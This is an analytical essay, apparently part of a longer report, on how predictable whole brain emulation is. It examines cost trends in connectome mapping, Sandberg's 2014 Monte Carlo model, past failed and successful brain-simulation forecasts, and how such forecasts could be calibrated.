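Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this kind of extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They went back to each past year in the records, extended the trend from the preceding few years, and compared the forecast with what happened. For a technology whose cost follows a steady trend plus random yearly shocks, the expected squared error is

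$$\Xi(\tau) = \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Here *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The error is in the logarithm of the cost, measured relative to the technology's usual yearly fluctuation. The first term in the brackets comes from random shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from estimating the growth rate from limited data, and it grows with the square of *τ*.

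With 17 years of data and a forecast 24 years ahead, as in the faster recording trend, the shocks contribute 24 and the uncertain growth rate contributes 34. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster fluctuate more. If recording fluctuates as much as their data suggest for a technology improving at its rate, the forecast would typically be off by a factor of about six in capability, or seven years in either direction.

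The seven-year error is probably too small. A version of the formula in which one year's surprise partly carries over into the next fits the historical errors well and gives larger errors at long range. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement. One was nuclear power, which appeared at about the same time as solar modules. Its cost roughly doubled or tripled, while the price of solar modules fell more than 2,000-fold. Seven years is also less than half the 17-year difference between the two recording forecasts, so the choice of period to extrapolate matters more than the random error around either trend.

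### Mapping costs fall in jumps

The fall in mapping costs that Schons describes, from $16,500 to $100 per neuron, took about 38 years, or about 17 years for each tenfold drop. At this pace, costs would fall another hundredfold by about 2059.

Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs $1,000 per neuron. For a mouse connectome to fit within $1 billion, he says, the whole process would have to cost about $10 per neuron, so the cost would have to fall by a factor of roughly 100 or more.

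In Wellcome's 2023 estimates, proofreading accounts for 88 to 95 percent of the cost of mapping a mouse brain. PATHFINDER's expected 80-fold reduction in proofreading would therefore make the whole map 7 to 16 times cheaper, which is equivalent to 15 to 21 years of the long-run trend. Imaging and tracing would then be the main expenses, and they would have to get cheaper to remove the rest of the wait. If proofreading were the only cost, the same reduction would be equivalent to about 33 years of the trend and would leave a wait of about two years.

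A chart in the summary by Zanichelli and colleagues shows the cost heading towards about $1 per neuron by 2030, nearly 30 years earlier than the long-run trend would reach it.

The long-run trend averages over very different methods. The worm's mappers traced neurons by hand on printed images with coloured pens, while software does most of the tracing today. A line from the worm's cost to today's doesn't show when the next change of method will come. The trend also rests on very few points, because the cost chart in the full report covers only three projects, on the worm, fly and zebrafish, plus experts' estimates of current costs. Farmer and Lafond's formula needs yearly data, so it doesn't strictly apply here, and even if it did, it would divide by zero with only three changes between data points.

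A forecaster who ignores PATHFINDER will probably predict too late a date. But one who includes it and also assumes costs will keep falling tenfold every 17 years may count some progress twice, because earlier software improvements helped produce that trend. The next improvement may also be small. Januszewski and Rieger reported a 4.4 percent cut in PATHFINDER's errors, which is worth about four months of the cost trend.

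### The last requirement sets the date

Imagine that an emulation needs three things, with a 50 percent chance of having enough computing power by 2040, a 50 percent chance of having the map, and a 50 percent chance of knowing how to turn the map into a working model. If the three are independent, the chance of having all of them by 2040 is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 12.5\%$$

Suppose an emulation has three requirements, each with a 50 percent chance of being met by a given year. If their dates are independent, the chance that all three are met by then is 12.5 percent. If the dates follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the chance is 25 percent. If the requirements are always met together, for example because all three depend on the same breakthrough in AI, it is 50 percent. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the odds for every requirement and still differ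 fourfold on the odds of an emulation.

Combining requirements also moves the median date later. If each requirement has a median date of 2040 and a standard deviation of 10 years, and the three are independent, the median date for meeting all three is 2048. With ten such requirements it is 2055, and the chance of meeting all ten by 2040 is about 1 in 1,000. A forecast that leaves out a requirement therefore tends to be too early.

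Alstott argues that forecasters can identify bottlenecks even when their forecasts are noisy. This seems plausible for a technology that is decades behind the others, since it would stand out even if every estimate were wrong by several years. Identifying the bottleneck early is useful because faster progress on anything else would not change the date.

Substitutes have the opposite effect. A laboratory could map a brain with either electron microscopy or expansion microscopy, so only one of them has to be ready. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of being ready by 2040, the chance that at least one will be ready by then is 75 percent.

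Some steps also can't start until others finish, so their durations add up. Three five-year projects take five years if they run at the same time and 15 if each depends on the one before. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats the final stages of a human emulation as largely sequential.

### Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg built a model that combines these uncertainties for a human emulation. It uses the Monte Carlo method, in which a program runs the same calculation many times with different random inputs and counts how often each result occurs. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures from these inputs:

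| Input | How the model chooses it |
|---|---|
| Biological detail needed | Random, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, with a spread of about one level on the 2008 roadmap's scale |
| Money for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely |
| Computing power per dollar | S-shaped curves fitted to random samples of historical data |
| Start of large-scale scanning research | Any year in the next 30, equally likely |
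| Time needed to develop scanning | Bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 10 years |
| Time needed to interpret the scans | Broader bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 years |

In each run, the level of detail determines how much computing power the emulation needs. The program multiplies the budget by the computing power available per dollar and finds the first year in which the project can afford enough. It then adds the development times for scanning and neuroscience to the year in which research starts. If a development time comes out negative, the program drops the minus sign. The emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

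$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

In the model, the dates for scanning and neuroscience are partly linked because they share a starting year. More funding lets a project buy its computer sooner but doesn't speed up scanning or neuroscience. In reality, more money would probably bring all three dates forward, which would link them more closely.

Sandberg made the computing curves S-shaped because he expected physical limits to slow progress eventually. The level at which they flatten is extremely uncertain. The 90 percent range for computing power per dollar in 2100 covers 37 orders of magnitude, and in 20 percent of the runs computers never become powerful enough for an emulation.

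Among the runs that succeed, a quarter do so before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4 percent succeed before 2040. The model's median date is therefore 2064 if emulation arrives at all. Including the runs that fail, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent in roughly the early 2070s. These figures all assume that scientists can learn to turn a scan into a working model. Sandberg left out the possibility that they can't because he saw no way to estimate it.

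Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Which requirement is met last affects how much warning people would get. If it is hardware, researchers will probably emulate smaller animals first, so others can see that a human emulation is coming. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of little apparent progress.

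Sandberg also ran the model with other assumptions about computing:

| Computing trend | Runs that never succeed | Median of successful runs | Middle half of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main data | 20% | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 |
| S-shaped curve, data from 2001 | 51% | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Exponential growth without a limit | None | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 |

The 2001 data give the earliest median date for emulation among successful runs, but a lower chance that it will ever happen. The overall chance is only about 25 percent by 2059 and never reaches 50 percent. Quoting only the median of the successful runs would make this version look like the most optimistic of the three.

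Assuming exponential growth delays the date by 51 years, even though such growth has no ceiling, because the fitted curve follows the slower long-term trend and misses the acceleration after 2000. Sandberg wrote that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically", but that seems to understate their effect on the date. The medians from the three versions of the model span 56 years, twice the width of the middle half of the results in any one version. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of computing trend, which each version holds fixed.

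The model also leaves out the cost of energy. Most of its emulations use much more power than a biological brain, and some would need more electricity than the world produces. Including energy costs would presumably make the predicted dates later.

### What has changed since 2014

Computing now looks less likely to be the main cause of delay. Schons estimates that a human simulation with the simplest neuron models would need about 20,000 GPUs, which is within the reach of a large data centre. However, memory is now one of the main hardware limits, whereas Sandberg assumed that storage would be adequate many years before processing speed was.

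The budget may also be too low. Sandberg's range for computing spending has a midpoint of about $32 million on a logarithmic scale, while Schons expects a human emulation to cost tens of billions in total. A project that spent $10 billion on computing could buy about 316 times as much computing power as one that spent $32 million. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a forecaster who made only this change would get a hardware date about 17 years earlier.

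The assumptions about scanning now look optimistic. Sandberg expected scanning to take about as long as the Human Genome Project, roughly a decade, and his distributions put the average date for scanning a human brain at about 2041. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* suggests 2050 to 2075 for a human connectome. Sandberg's model also has no budget for scanning, so it leaves out delays from a lack of money for microscopes.

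Experts still disagree widely about this cost. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarizes a talk by Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, on uploading a human within five years. He proposed that researchers could scan every synapse in a brain within a year for less than $100 million. Schons's estimate for a first human connectome is 1,000 times higher.

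The forecast for neuroscience has probably changed least. At the same workshop, 15 years after co-writing the roadmap, Sandberg still listed interpreting scans among the main challenges. In the 2014 model, neuroscience was the last requirement to be met in about four out of five scenarios where hardware was not the last. If computing is no longer the bottleneck, the date depends mostly on neuroscience, which is the input with the least evidence behind it.

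Sandberg recognized this problem. He noted that faster progress in computing would make the model's result more uncertain, because more would depend on scanning and neuroscience. He also doubted that anyone could forecast the neuroscience from similar past projects. Researchers would have to learn a great deal about brain emulation before they knew which projects were similar, and by then the comparison would be of little use. He described the model as largely a way of combining his own guesses, which others could replace with better ones.

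### Does emulation need a tool that doesn't exist?

In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) examined whether a human emulation was plausible by 2063. They wrote the paper in 2013 and looked 50 years ahead, so the date's closeness to Sandberg's 2064 is a coincidence.

Eth and colleagues considered four technologies necessary for emulation: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and environment, which has no separate date in Sandberg's model. They then built four scenarios around the two factors they found most uncertain, which were whether engineers would develop tiny probes that could collect data throughout a living brain and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive.

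In the scenario they judged most likely, emulation succeeds and people use it for "moderately cooperative ends". This is weaker than a forecast that emulation will probably exist by 2063, because the most likely of four scenarios could have a probability only slightly above 25 percent. The second factor mainly affects how people use emulations, so the scenarios are more useful for thinking about the consequences than for predicting a date.

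The probes matter much more for the timeline. Eth (2017) argued in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that emulation is unlikely without them. Much of the brain's information processing takes place inside cells and synapses. MRI is too coarse to observe this in a living brain, and electrodes that measure individual cells in detail can cover only a few at a time. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed combining large-scale scans with laboratory experiments on neurons. Eth doubted that this would provide enough detail, partly because neurons in a dish can behave differently from those in a living brain.

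The complexity inside neurons doesn't by itself show that probes are necessary, because researchers might be able to infer function from structure. The case for probes is stronger for plasticity, which existing methods can't track across a whole brain. Eth was also discussing emulating a particular person, and described a generic human brain as an intermediate case that may require less detail.

Treating the probes as a possible extra requirement shows how much this disagreement could matter. If there is a 30 percent chance that emulation needs them, and a 20 percent chance that they will exist by 2064 if it does, Sandberg's overall chance of 40 percent becomes

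$$0.40 \times (0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.20) \approx 30\%$$

This assumes that progress on the probes is independent of everything else in the model. Someone certain that emulation needs the probes would lower the chance to 8 percent while keeping Sandberg's other assumptions.

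## How have earlier forecasts turned out, and can today's be calibrated?

Several forecasts about brain models have reached their target dates. Those about how many neurons a computer could simulate were fairly accurate, but those about building a model that works like a human brain failed. No forecast of a mammal emulation has come true yet, so there is no record for judging the probabilities that forecasters give today.

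### A human brain in ten years

In July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that building a human brain was not impossible. Fildes's BBC News article, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, quoted him as saying "we can do it in 10 years". Markram said that if the attempt succeeded, he would send TED a hologram to talk. A model that can give a talk has to behave like a person, so he was forecasting fidelity as well as size. Exactly ten years later, *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) concluded that he had not succeeded.

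Markram had earlier been much more cautious. In 2006, soon after starting the Blue Brain Project to model rat cortex, he said that the work "may not be completed in our lifetime", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. By 2009 the project had simulated parts of a rat's brain, but that did little to justify his new forecast of a simulated human brain within ten years.

Markram later founded the Human Brain Project, which the European Union began funding in 2013. In its first year he said it could simulate a human brain at the level of cells within a decade, which moved the deadline to 2023. The project, which employed about 500 scientists, ended in September 2023. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that it never simulated the whole human brain. One of its more detailed products was a map of part of the hippocampus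 with about 5 million neurons, or one for every 17,000 in the brain.

Full funding would hardly have made Markram's forecast come true. A year after the project ended, the largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped down to its synapses was still about one cubic millimetre. Markram could argue that he never got the conditions his forecast assumed. The project received €607 million of the €1 billion it expected. In 2014, more than 150 scientists signed a letter protesting about its management and scientific direction, and the following February its board replaced the three-person executive committee that included him.

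The project did better as science than as a forecast. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* summarizes the European Commission's ten-year assessment, in which a panel of outside scientists credited the project with major contributions to brain research. The project created EBRAINS, a data platform, but the panel was independent. Many neuroscientists had correctly said from the start that the goal of simulating a human brain was far-fetched.

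### Forecasts of size

In *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (November 2019), Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki described a simulation with 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses on Japan's K supercomputer. It ran about 350 times slower than real time. They expected a simulation on the scale of the whole human cortex "within the next 5 years", and thought the supercomputers of the 2020s could simulate the whole brain.

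Both happened roughly on schedule, with Lu and colleagues' simulation in 2024 and Feng and colleagues' in 2026. The forecasts look less accurate if the number of connections matters. Igarashi and colleagues had given each neuron about 3,800 connections on average, based on measurements from mice, while Lu and colleagues' model had fewer than 600.

This forecast had several advantages over Markram's. The human cortex has 16 billion neurons, so the model had to grow by a factor of only 2.6. Tests on K had shown that the running time hardly changed when the researchers added processors and neurons together. The next Japanese supercomputer was already on its way, with about 20 times the computing performance per node. The forecasters also worked on the step they were forecasting. Igarashi also made the 2025 forecast of a mouse simulation in about 2034, and the earlier success is a reason to trust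 the computing part of that forecast, but not the part that depends on how quickly other people will collect the brain data.

People have long confused the size of a brain simulation with its fidelity. In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain. The model had a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses and won the Gordon Bell prize for supercomputing. According to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, Markram disputed the claim in an open letter to IBM's chief technical officer, months after making his own promise at TED. IBM's model already had more neurons than a marmoset's brain, yet Igarashi does not expect a marmoset simulation based on adequate biological data until about 2044.

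### What the 2008 roadmap expected

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated when computers would be powerful enough for emulation, but not when emulation would be achieved. For each level of biological detail, they calculated when $1 million would buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain. They used two trends, a fast one from supercomputers and a slower one from ordinary computers. For a model with simple spiking neurons, which they thought would need 10¹⁸ operations a second, the fast trend gave 2019 and the slow one 2042.

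The fast trend was too optimistic. In late 2019, Igarashi and colleagues were still waiting for the first supercomputer of that speed at any price. For a more detailed model with electrical compartments, the fast trend implied that $1 billion would buy 10²² operations a second by about 2022. El Capitan is still more than 5,000 times slower. The slow trend's date hasn't arrived yet. Because the two dates are 23 years apart, it would have been hard for both to be wrong.

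In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if models at this electrical level are enough, "full human brain emulations should be possible before mid-century", with simple mammals one or two decades earlier. That puts the mouse between about 2030 and 2040. Writing 18 years later, Schons gives nearly the same dates, the 2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human. The agreement could mean that the field is on schedule, but it may be a coincidence, because the 2008 dates came from computing trends alone and Schons's depend mainly on brain data and money.

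The roadmap also lists milestones on the way to a human emulation. They have no dates, so nobody can say they are late, but progress has been uneven:

| Milestone in the 2008 roadmap | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A simulated animal body | Exists for worms and flies |
| A simulated organism, with nerves, body and surroundings | Partly done for the worm |
| All of a scan's relevant functional properties worked out | Partial success in small circuits |
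| A complete inventory of one nervous system, including its electrical properties | Not done, even for the worm |
| An emulation of a worm or similar animal | Not done |
| An emulation of an insect or snail that can learn | Not done |

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote 18 years ago that computers could already run detailed models of a fruit fly's brain. No one has emulated a fly's brain since, which is good evidence that the date when computers become fast enough is a poor guide to when an emulation will be built.

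Some of their other judgements have held up well. They warned that the worm's tiny neurons were difficult to measure, named fruit flies as a promising alternative, and thought the first emulated animal might be something more complex than a worm. They also expected the technologies specific to emulation, such as scanning large volumes and identifying synapses automatically, to be the hardest to forecast because few people worked on them. Researchers first reported expansion microscopy in 2015, for example, so a forecaster in 2008 had no trend to extrapolate.

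### Hopes and doubts about mapping

Around 2023, a writer on an online forum argued it was "not crazy to hope" for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and human brains in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led the mapping of the fly brain replied that even a mouse connectome within roughly a decade was somewhat optimistic. The engineer expected a primate connectome to take a few decades and called proofreading the biggest bottleneck.

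The engineer's view looks much better so far. Imaging even a marmoset brain by the end of 2029 would take about 530 of the fastest projected electron microscopes, running from now on, and nobody has announced such a project. Yet the forum writer's statement will not strictly have been wrong, because the writer told the engineer it meant only that these maps were not completely impossible, which would remain true however late they came.

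Pessimists have been wrong about mapping too. The Allen Institute describes the wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, now public, as "something long thought impossible". Schons recalls finding brain emulation absurd in 2023, after reading Wellcome's estimates for a mouse connectome. Within three years he thought $100 million might be enough. He had good reasons to change his mind, including PATHFINDER, but an estimate that fell so far in three years could also rise again if the new methods work less well than expected.

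### What calibration means

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A weather forecaster can check this within a year or two by counting how often it rained after forecasts of each probability.

The check requires many results because luck has a large effect on a few. If a forecaster makes *n* independent forecasts with probability *p*, and *p* is correct, the share that come true will typically differ from *p* by about

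$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For ten forecasts made at 70 percent, the standard error of the success rate is about 14 percentage points, so getting six right instead of seven could easily be chance. Reducing the error to 5 points takes about 84 forecasts. With that many, an observer could usually distinguish a forecaster whose events happen 70 percent of the time from one whose events happen 60 percent of the time.

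Metaculus had 173 people forecasting a full human emulation, but they were all forecasting the same event, so there will be only one result to check them against. That result will show which forecasters were closer, but not whether the group's probabilities are reliable in general.

Calibration is also not enough to make forecasts useful. If a third of all research projects finish on time, a forecaster who gives every project a one-in-three chance will be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between projects. That requires what researchers call discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

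### How good are experts at looking far ahead?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected some of the best evidence on expert forecasting, mostly from politics. *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on his book of the same name, reports that the experts he studied averaged 12 years' experience in their fields, yet when there were three possible outcomes, their forecasts were barely better than giving each a 33 percent chance. The experts were more accurate than undergraduates, but those forecasting in their own field were no more accurate than other experts. Specialist knowledge increased confidence more than accuracy.

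A later study covers periods closer to those in emulation forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted which countries would acquire nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but not changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on topics where specialists had no advantage even in the shorter forecasts.

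If the same is true of neuroscience, researchers could learn something about long-range forecasts by scoring short-range ones. A specialist who can't predict next year's proofreading costs better than an informed outsider probably deserves no more trust than the outsider on forecasts for 2045. The comparison is loose, though, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, such as borders, while an emulation would be the first of its kind.

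There is little evidence from other subjects because people have rarely written long-range forecasts in a form that anyone can score. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, published by the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explains that vague wording can make a forecast difficult or impossible to judge afterwards. Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts and found its results hard to learn from too, partly for the same reason. It notes that even precise forecasts can become impossible to check, since the information may be secret or hard to find, or the agency that measured something when the forecast was made may no longer measure it.

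### Why nobody can calibrate emulation forecasts yet

The most basic difficulty in calibrating today's forecasts is that few forecasts of a mammal emulation have reached their dates, and none has come true. Those few are also biased toward optimism, because the forecasts with the earliest dates come due first. For example, suppose ten people had made forecasts in 2009 for the first human emulation, with dates spaced every ten years from 2019 to 2109, and it eventually arrives in 2064. The group's median date would be exactly right, but only the 2019 forecast would have come due by now, and judged by that one the group would look far too optimistic. Markram's failure is therefore strong evidence against his own forecast but much weaker evidence against forecasts with later dates.

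The survey of neuroscientists will take even longer to check. Its earliest median date is 2035, the year by which respondents gave a worm emulation a 10 percent chance. If there is no such emulation by then, that will be consistent with their estimate, but also with an estimate of 1 percent.

The forecasts also have different targets, which further reduces the number of usable results. A mouse simulation in 2034 could confirm Igarashi's forecast without testing the survey's. Some of the most prominent forecasts, including Schons's and Markram's, don't include probabilities. Markram's failure would count heavily against his judgement if he privately thought his chance of success was 95 percent, but would be only weak evidence about it if he thought the chance was 30 percent.

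Many forecasters also have something to gain from an early date. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who did not work on the Human Brain Project, told Scientific American that the project might not have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". Zanichelli and colleagues write that they hope their report will attract new talent to brain emulation. Andregg lists Sandberg among Eon's advisers, and Sandberg also co-wrote the 2008 roadmap and built the 2014 model. These interests don't make their forecasts wrong, and people who work on a technology usually know the most about it. Sandberg's median date of 2064 is also late for someone trying to promote the technology. But without past results, readers can't tell how large any bias is or correct for it.

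The field is also so small that its forecasts can share mistakes. Schons thanks Sandberg, Andregg, Payne and several engineers who developed PATHFINDER's software for their help. If they all overestimate how well PATHFINDER will work on a whole brain, several forecasts that look independent will be wrong for the same reason.

Finally, nobody is an expert in every step of brain emulation. A microscope engineer may forecast imaging speeds well but have no special insight into whether wiring predicts a neuron's behaviour. The neuroscientists in the survey knew about memory or computation, but few are likely to have estimated the cost of 20 electron microscopes. The Princeton engineer who predicted a slow path to primate connectomes pointed out that other people in the laboratory were the neuroscientists. A good record of forecasting one step is useful, but the date of emulation may depend on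 a different one.

### How much would a missed date prove?

Suppose one forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that somebody will emulate a mouse by the end of 2034, and another gives less than 10 percent. The second resembles the typical neuroscientist in the survey, who didn't reach 10 percent until 2045. To see how much a result favours one forecaster over the other, compare the probabilities they gave to what happened. If no emulation appears, the first had given this outcome a 50 percent chance and the second between 90 and 100 percent. The ratio is

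$$\frac{0.9 \text{ to } 1}{0.5} = 1.8 \text{ to } 2$$

The evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of at most two, so someone who first trusted both equally should now be at most about two-thirds confident in the second. That is little evidence for eight years of waiting, and a reasonable person could still side with the first.

An emulation in 2034 would be far more informative, because the first forecaster gave it a 50 percent chance and the second less than 10 percent. It would favour the first forecaster by a factor of more than five, or by a factor of 50 if the second had said 1 percent.

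It would take seven independent misses of this kind to favour the second forecaster by more than 100 to 1. Missed forecasts about mice, rats and marmosets would not count as three independent misses, because the same missing technology would probably delay all of them.

### Is the Human Genome Project a good comparison?

When a project has no track record, forecasters often look at how long similar projects took. For brain emulation, they usually choose the Human Genome Project. Sandberg used its length as a guide to how long scanning would take, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* proposes a coalition to emulate a human brain on the scale of the genome project or the particle physics laboratory CERN.

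The Human Genome Project is an encouraging precedent. It began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and a budget of about $3 billion. Its leaders declared it complete in 2003, two years early, although about 8 percent of the sequence was missing and other researchers didn't fill the last gaps until 2022. Genome sequencing and connectomics both use machines to collect a huge amount of data, which then has to be assembled from fragments and corrected, and the cost of both falls as more of the work is automated.

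But DNA is much easier to read than a brain. A laboratory can copy DNA repeatedly and read it again if the first attempt fails, but it can't replace a damaged slice of brain. A genome is also a single sequence written in four letters, its length was roughly known in advance, and the basic method of sequencing already worked in 1990. Nobody has yet shown that any method can map a whole mouse brain at an affordable price, and researchers disagree about which molecules a scan has to include.

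The larger problem is that sequencing the genome is comparable to mapping the connectome, not to emulating the brain. The equivalent of an emulation would be a program that used the genome sequence to predict how a whole person develops and behaves, and nobody has written one in the 23 years since the Human Genome Project ended. The comparison is therefore useful only for forecasting when the connectome will be mapped.

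Using the Human Genome Project as the comparison also means choosing a project that succeeded. The Human Brain Project is closer to emulation in its subject and had a similar mix of public money and large teams, but it missed its main goal completely. A forecaster who starts from the Human Genome Project will expect a large, well-funded effort to finish on time, while one who starts from the Human Brain Project will expect it to change its goals halfway through. Because there are only two cases and neither closely resembles whole brain emulation, choosing between them is mostly a matter of judgement.

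### Forecasts that will come due by 2034

Several nearer events have dates, so researchers could use them to start building a record.

| Date | Event | What success would establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | A finished connectome of the zebrafish in ZAPBench | Researchers can record a vertebrate's brain and then map it | Whether its wiring predicts the recorded activity |
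| March 2028 | Eon's emulation of a mouse brain | Eon can run a network of 70 million neurons | Whether it has a mouse's wiring or behaves like one |
| 2028 | A scan of a thirtieth of a mouse brain by BRAIN CONNECTS | Imaging works on about 17 times the volume of the MICrONS map | What it costs to correct a whole brain |
| June 2031 | A public connectome of exascale size | Laboratories can image and store about a mouse brain's worth of data | Whether the tracing is accurate, and how the neurons behave |
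| 2034 | An accurate emulation of a fly or small fish | Existing kinds of data are enough for a small brain | Whether the method works in a mammal that nobody can fully record |

The zebrafish connectome has the nearest deadline. Schons reported that its makers expected to finish it in 2026, and less than four weeks of the year remain. A delay of some months would be slight evidence that proofreading still takes longer than the people doing it expect, though it would not be a serious failure for a project of this kind.

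The Decoder's report of Eon's two-year plan gives the clearest deadline in the table, but the outcome will probably do little to show which of the main forecasters is more accurate. Igarashi, Schons and the surveyed neuroscientists all give later dates for a mouse, so a failure by Eon would be consistent with all their forecasts. A success would count against all of them, but only if outside researchers agreed that Eon had succeeded.

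The BRAIN CONNECTS figure is a goal, not a forecast. If the programme scans less than a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, the reason could be a budget cut rather than a problem with the technology. The most useful result may be how many hours people spend correcting the scan. At PATHFINDER's current rate, correcting a thirtieth of the brain should take about 120 person-years. If it takes 1,000, the whole brain would need about 30,000 instead of 3,600, and the map would probably not be finished until well after the 2030s unless the software improved.

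The exascale question on Metaculus has the advantage of a stated probability, 58 percent in October 2025. But a team could finish a mouse connectome without meeting the target as worded, because the images of a whole mouse brain may fill only half an exabyte, or less with compression.

A fly or fish emulation would probably change forecasts for the mouse more than any other event in the table, except a convincing mouse emulation itself, because Schons's date for the mouse depends on it. Suppose a forecaster thinks a mouse emulation has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2045 if the small brain is emulated by 2034, and a 15 percent chance if it isn't. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the forecaster should now give the mouse a 37.5 percent chance. By 2034 that figure will rise or fall by 22.5 points, depending on the outcome.

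For the result to count, forecasters would have to agree beforehand on what an accurate fly emulation is and who will judge it. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools of thought negotiate such bets and stake their reputations on them. The wording could start from the 2008 roadmap, which distinguishes a model that produces basic brain states such as sleep and waking, one that shows the full range of a species' behaviour and can learn, and one that resembles a particular individual's brain more than any other. None of these criteria includes the number of neurons, so nobody could win the bet just by using a larger computer. Schons and a sceptic could each write down a probability that the second kind of model will exist for a fly by the end of 2034. They could add yearly questions about proofreading hours, recording speed and the largest volume mapped. Ten such questions a year would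 produce about 80 results by then, close to the number needed to check calibration at one level of probability, although results that depend on the same technology would provide less evidence.
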